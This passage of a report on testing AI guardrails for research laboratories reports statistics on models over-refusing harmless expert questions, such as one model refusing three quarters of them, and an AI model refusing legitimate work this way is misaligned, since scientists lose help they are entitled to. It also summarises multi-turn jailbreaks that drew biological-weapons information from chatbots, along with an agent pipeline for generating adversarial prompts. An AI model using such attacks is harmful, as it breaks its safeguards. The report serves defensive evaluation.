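A system isn't necessarily unsafe when its guard blocks 0% of attacks. When the requests were in images, one model behind a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 by itself. Attacks on the other model succeeded about 60% of the time with or without a text-only guard, but only 2% of the time with a guard that could also read images. The text-only guards blocked none of the harmless images either, because they never received any images. A laboratory whose staff upload scanned pages or photographs of gels should therefore test those formats separately.

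Tests that use harmful requests also need a matching set of harmless ones. On Google's Gemini models, the defence that scored best on safety in the study refused 74% to 100% of the matched harmless requests.

Customers of a commercial service usually can't switch off the provider's guard, but they can look for signs of it. When Weidener and colleagues sent their 15 should-refuse prompts to four Claude models, every refusal came back marked as filtered content. In another test, changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of two Claude models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for three models from other companies. Both results suggest that a filter outside the Claude models made many of the decisions, though neither proves it.

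### Cisco's multi-turn tests

According to Constantin, researchers at Cisco got past the biology safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in July 2026, obtaining information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation. Cisco sells security products for AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that built-in safeguards are not enough. This doesn't justify dismissing the result, but it is a reason to want independent replication. How serious the result is depends on what the chatbots revealed, which could be anything from history to practical instructions.

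The 88% figure in the headlines appears to come from an earlier Cisco report about a different model and mostly different subjects. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models in May with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table gives attack success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
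| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

A good score on single prompts did not guarantee a good score over several turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly equal on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude. Turning on Grok's reasoning roughly halved its multi-turn failures, so a laboratory that tests one configuration and then uses another may learn little about its actual risk.

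Nova Micro and Amazon's two other models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. The single prompts and multi-turn attacks used different techniques, so this doesn't mean that longer conversations made the models safer.

Conley and Chang tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product may have. Cisco's team also favoured prompts that had often succeeded before, and many of these prompts concerned general subjects such as hate speech. The percentages are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often attacks succeed in real use. They are the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success may be higher, because each conversation contained about five attacks on average.

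### Benchmarks for science

Two large benchmarks from 2024 cover requests that involve scientific knowledge. SciSafeEval includes tasks written in molecular, protein and genetic notation as well as ordinary language, and ChemSafetyBench covers the properties, uses and synthesis of chemicals. Their published results are for models that are now old. The table compares the two benchmarks with LabSafety Bench and three others from earlier in the report.

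| Benchmark | Size | What it measures | Disguised requests | Harmless expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciSafeEval | 31,840 requests in four fields | Refusal of hazardous tasks | Yes | No |
| ChemSafetyBench | Over 30,000 chemistry questions | Accuracy and safety of answers | Yes | No separate set |
| LabSafety Bench | 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios | Knowledge of laboratory hazards | No | Yes, but it scores accuracy, not refusals |
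| *SoSBench* | 3,000 prompts in six fields | Answers that break safety policies | In an additional test | No |
| RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues | 141 protein-design prompts and 15 that models should refuse | Refusals at three levels of risk | No | Yes, 47 |
| SciHazard, by Li and colleagues | 3,000 questions in 12 fields | Refusals and the harmfulness of answers | Not in the main test | Yes, 600 |

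None of the six covers a wide range of fields and includes both disguised requests and harmless expert questions in its main test. An institution that wants to measure misses and false positives under attack would need more than one.

Guardrails can fail much more often when harmful requests are disguised. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) includes harmful questions from several sciences. When researchers asked these questions directly, models gave harmful answers about 23% to 26% of the time on average, depending on the model. Jailbreaks raised these rates sharply in nearly every field. Medicine and chemistry were among the safer fields when the questions were direct, but jailbreaks made them much less safe in weaker models.

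Guardrails were weakest in pharmacology for direct questions in that benchmark, and for most models in *SoSBench*. GPT-5, for instance, broke safety policies in 41.8% of its pharmacology answers and 10.8% of its biology answers. Earlier safety tests covered pharmacology less, which may have given developers less reason to work on it.

Li and colleagues wrote their 600 harmless questions by taking hazardous ones, keeping the alarming words and changing the purpose to defence, detection or emergency response. The table gives refusal rates for five of the 31 systems they tested. The last column is Youden's J, the refusal rate on hazardous questions minus the rate on harmless ones. It is zero for a model that refuses every question or none.

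| Model | Hazardous refused | Harmless refused | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 65.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 8.8% | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | −7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | −20.3 |

Two of the models refused harmless questions more often than hazardous ones. The harmless questions sounded unusually alarming, so ordinary scientists would probably be refused less often. But a test with only hazardous questions would have ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 well above GPT-5.4 without showing that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused three quarters of the harmless questions.

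Refusal rates also leave out what a model writes when it does answer. Li and colleagues scored each answer as

harm = severity of the question × (practicality + new risk) ÷ 8,

where severity runs from 1 to 5 and the other two ratings from 1 to 4. A refusal scores zero. The answers that GPT-5.4 gave averaged 1.78, while those from o3 averaged 3.37. Averaged over all the hazardous questions, including refusals, o3 still did better, with 0.60 compared with 1.44. Li and colleagues warn that o3's low total depends on its refusals, which became much less frequent when it worked as a research agent. Its refusal rate fell from 82.2% to 45.0% in OpenAI's Deep Research tool.

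Binary scores can hide partial help. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models often added warnings or left out some details on the riskiest prompts but still helped with the task. A laboratory might want that response to some questions but not others, so its test needs a category between refusal and full help.

Even an average refusal rate for a whole field can be too coarse, because rates can vary widely within the field. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusals on five of eight medical and biological benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. It also found that, on a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable refused nearly all the cases of inherited metabolic disease but answered far more of those involving autoimmune disease in adults. The model refused one case of Marfan syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, and answered another.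 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August, after these tests, so the rates have probably changed.

### Argonne's benchmark generator

Writing specialist test prompts by hand is slow. Chaturvedi and colleagues, two of whom work on AI at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, propose dividing the work among five kinds of AI agent:

1. An orchestrator chooses the scientific field, the type of attack and the number of prompts.
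2. A domain expert suggests realistic scenarios from that field.
3. An adversary turns each scenario into draft prompts.
4. A refiner scores each draft for clarity, effectiveness and subtlety, and returns weak ones with comments.
5. A quality controller removes near-duplicates and tries the rest on several models and safety filters. People can review doubtful cases.

A draft passes the fourth step only if its lowest score reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, a draft with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 would fail, even though its average is 0.7. This keeps an effective but obvious attack from passing because of one high score.

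The proposal addresses a weakness of general benchmarks, which seldom contain hazards only a specialist would recognise. But the quality controller keeps prompts that succeed against existing models and filters, so the finished set would exaggerate how often those systems fail. Suppose a guard catches 950 of 1,000 drafts and the controller keeps only the 50 that got through. The guard would score 0% on the finished benchmark, although it caught 95% of the drafts. Developers could use such a set to find and fix weaknesses, but not to estimate an ordinary miss rate. The design also produces no harmless counterparts, so testers would have to measure false positives separately.

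The 2026 paper includes a few sample prompts that worked on older models, but no measurements of the generator. Argonne National Laboratory's *Making LLMs Safer for Scientific Applications* describes a June presentation of the work and says the team is still developing a prototype. The team does not appear to have published measurements since.

### A test plan for a research institution

An institution can run a useful test with a simpler setup. The most important part is a set of prompts from its own fields.

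1. **Define the system.** Record the model version, settings, standing instructions, connected tools and any fallback model. Test the complete system as staff will use it.
2. **Collect prompts from each field.** Ask staff for real questions, with confidential details removed, and include the files, images, code and notation they normally send. Add some newly written questions and some that fall outside the assistant's job.
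3. **Get expert labels.** Have two specialists label each prompt before they know what the guardrail did. They should judge separately whether the request is harmful, whether it is in scope and what a good answer would contain, and a third specialist can settle disagreements.
4. **Control the hazardous prompts.** Have the biosafety or security office choose an existing restricted set and store it securely, so that staff don't write new dangerous requests. Agree the test with the provider first, because it could otherwise lead to a suspended account.
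5. **Run each prompt several times.** Record whether the system answered fully, answered partly, refused or switched models, and which layer acted if the logs show it. For any guard the institution controls, repeat the test with that guard off.
6. **Let people attack the system.** Give testers who know the defence a fixed number of hours, and report the hours and attempts along with what they found.
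7. **Report errors by field.** Give misses and false positives separately, with the number of prompts behind each figure.

Small samples make the results of the last step imprecise. If the guardrail blocks none of 50 harmless virology questions, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. If it blocks 10 of the 50, the measured rate is 20%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *SoSBench* has a 300-prompt version whose overall scores track those of the full set almost perfectly across models. But it contains only 50 prompts per field, so it is better for choosing between models than for measuring one department's risk.

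The institution should repeat the test after every update to the model, guardrail, instructions or tools, because newer versions are not always better. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 was worse than earlier versions at separating benign from dual-use prompts. Its score on Youden's J, a measure of that ability, was 65% lower, and it was no better at catching the dual-use prompts. Providers can also change their safeguards without changing a model's name, so a short monthly test is worthwhile even without an announced update.

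Each retest should combine the old prompts with some new ones. Reusing the old prompts makes small changes easier to detect, because only prompts whose outcome changed count in the comparison. Suppose that after an update, a guardrail blocks 12 harmless questions it used to allow and allows 3 it used to block. If the update had made no real difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time. Specialists should then check whether the 12 newly blocked questions share a subject, file type or notation, and report any pattern to whoever maintains the guardrail.
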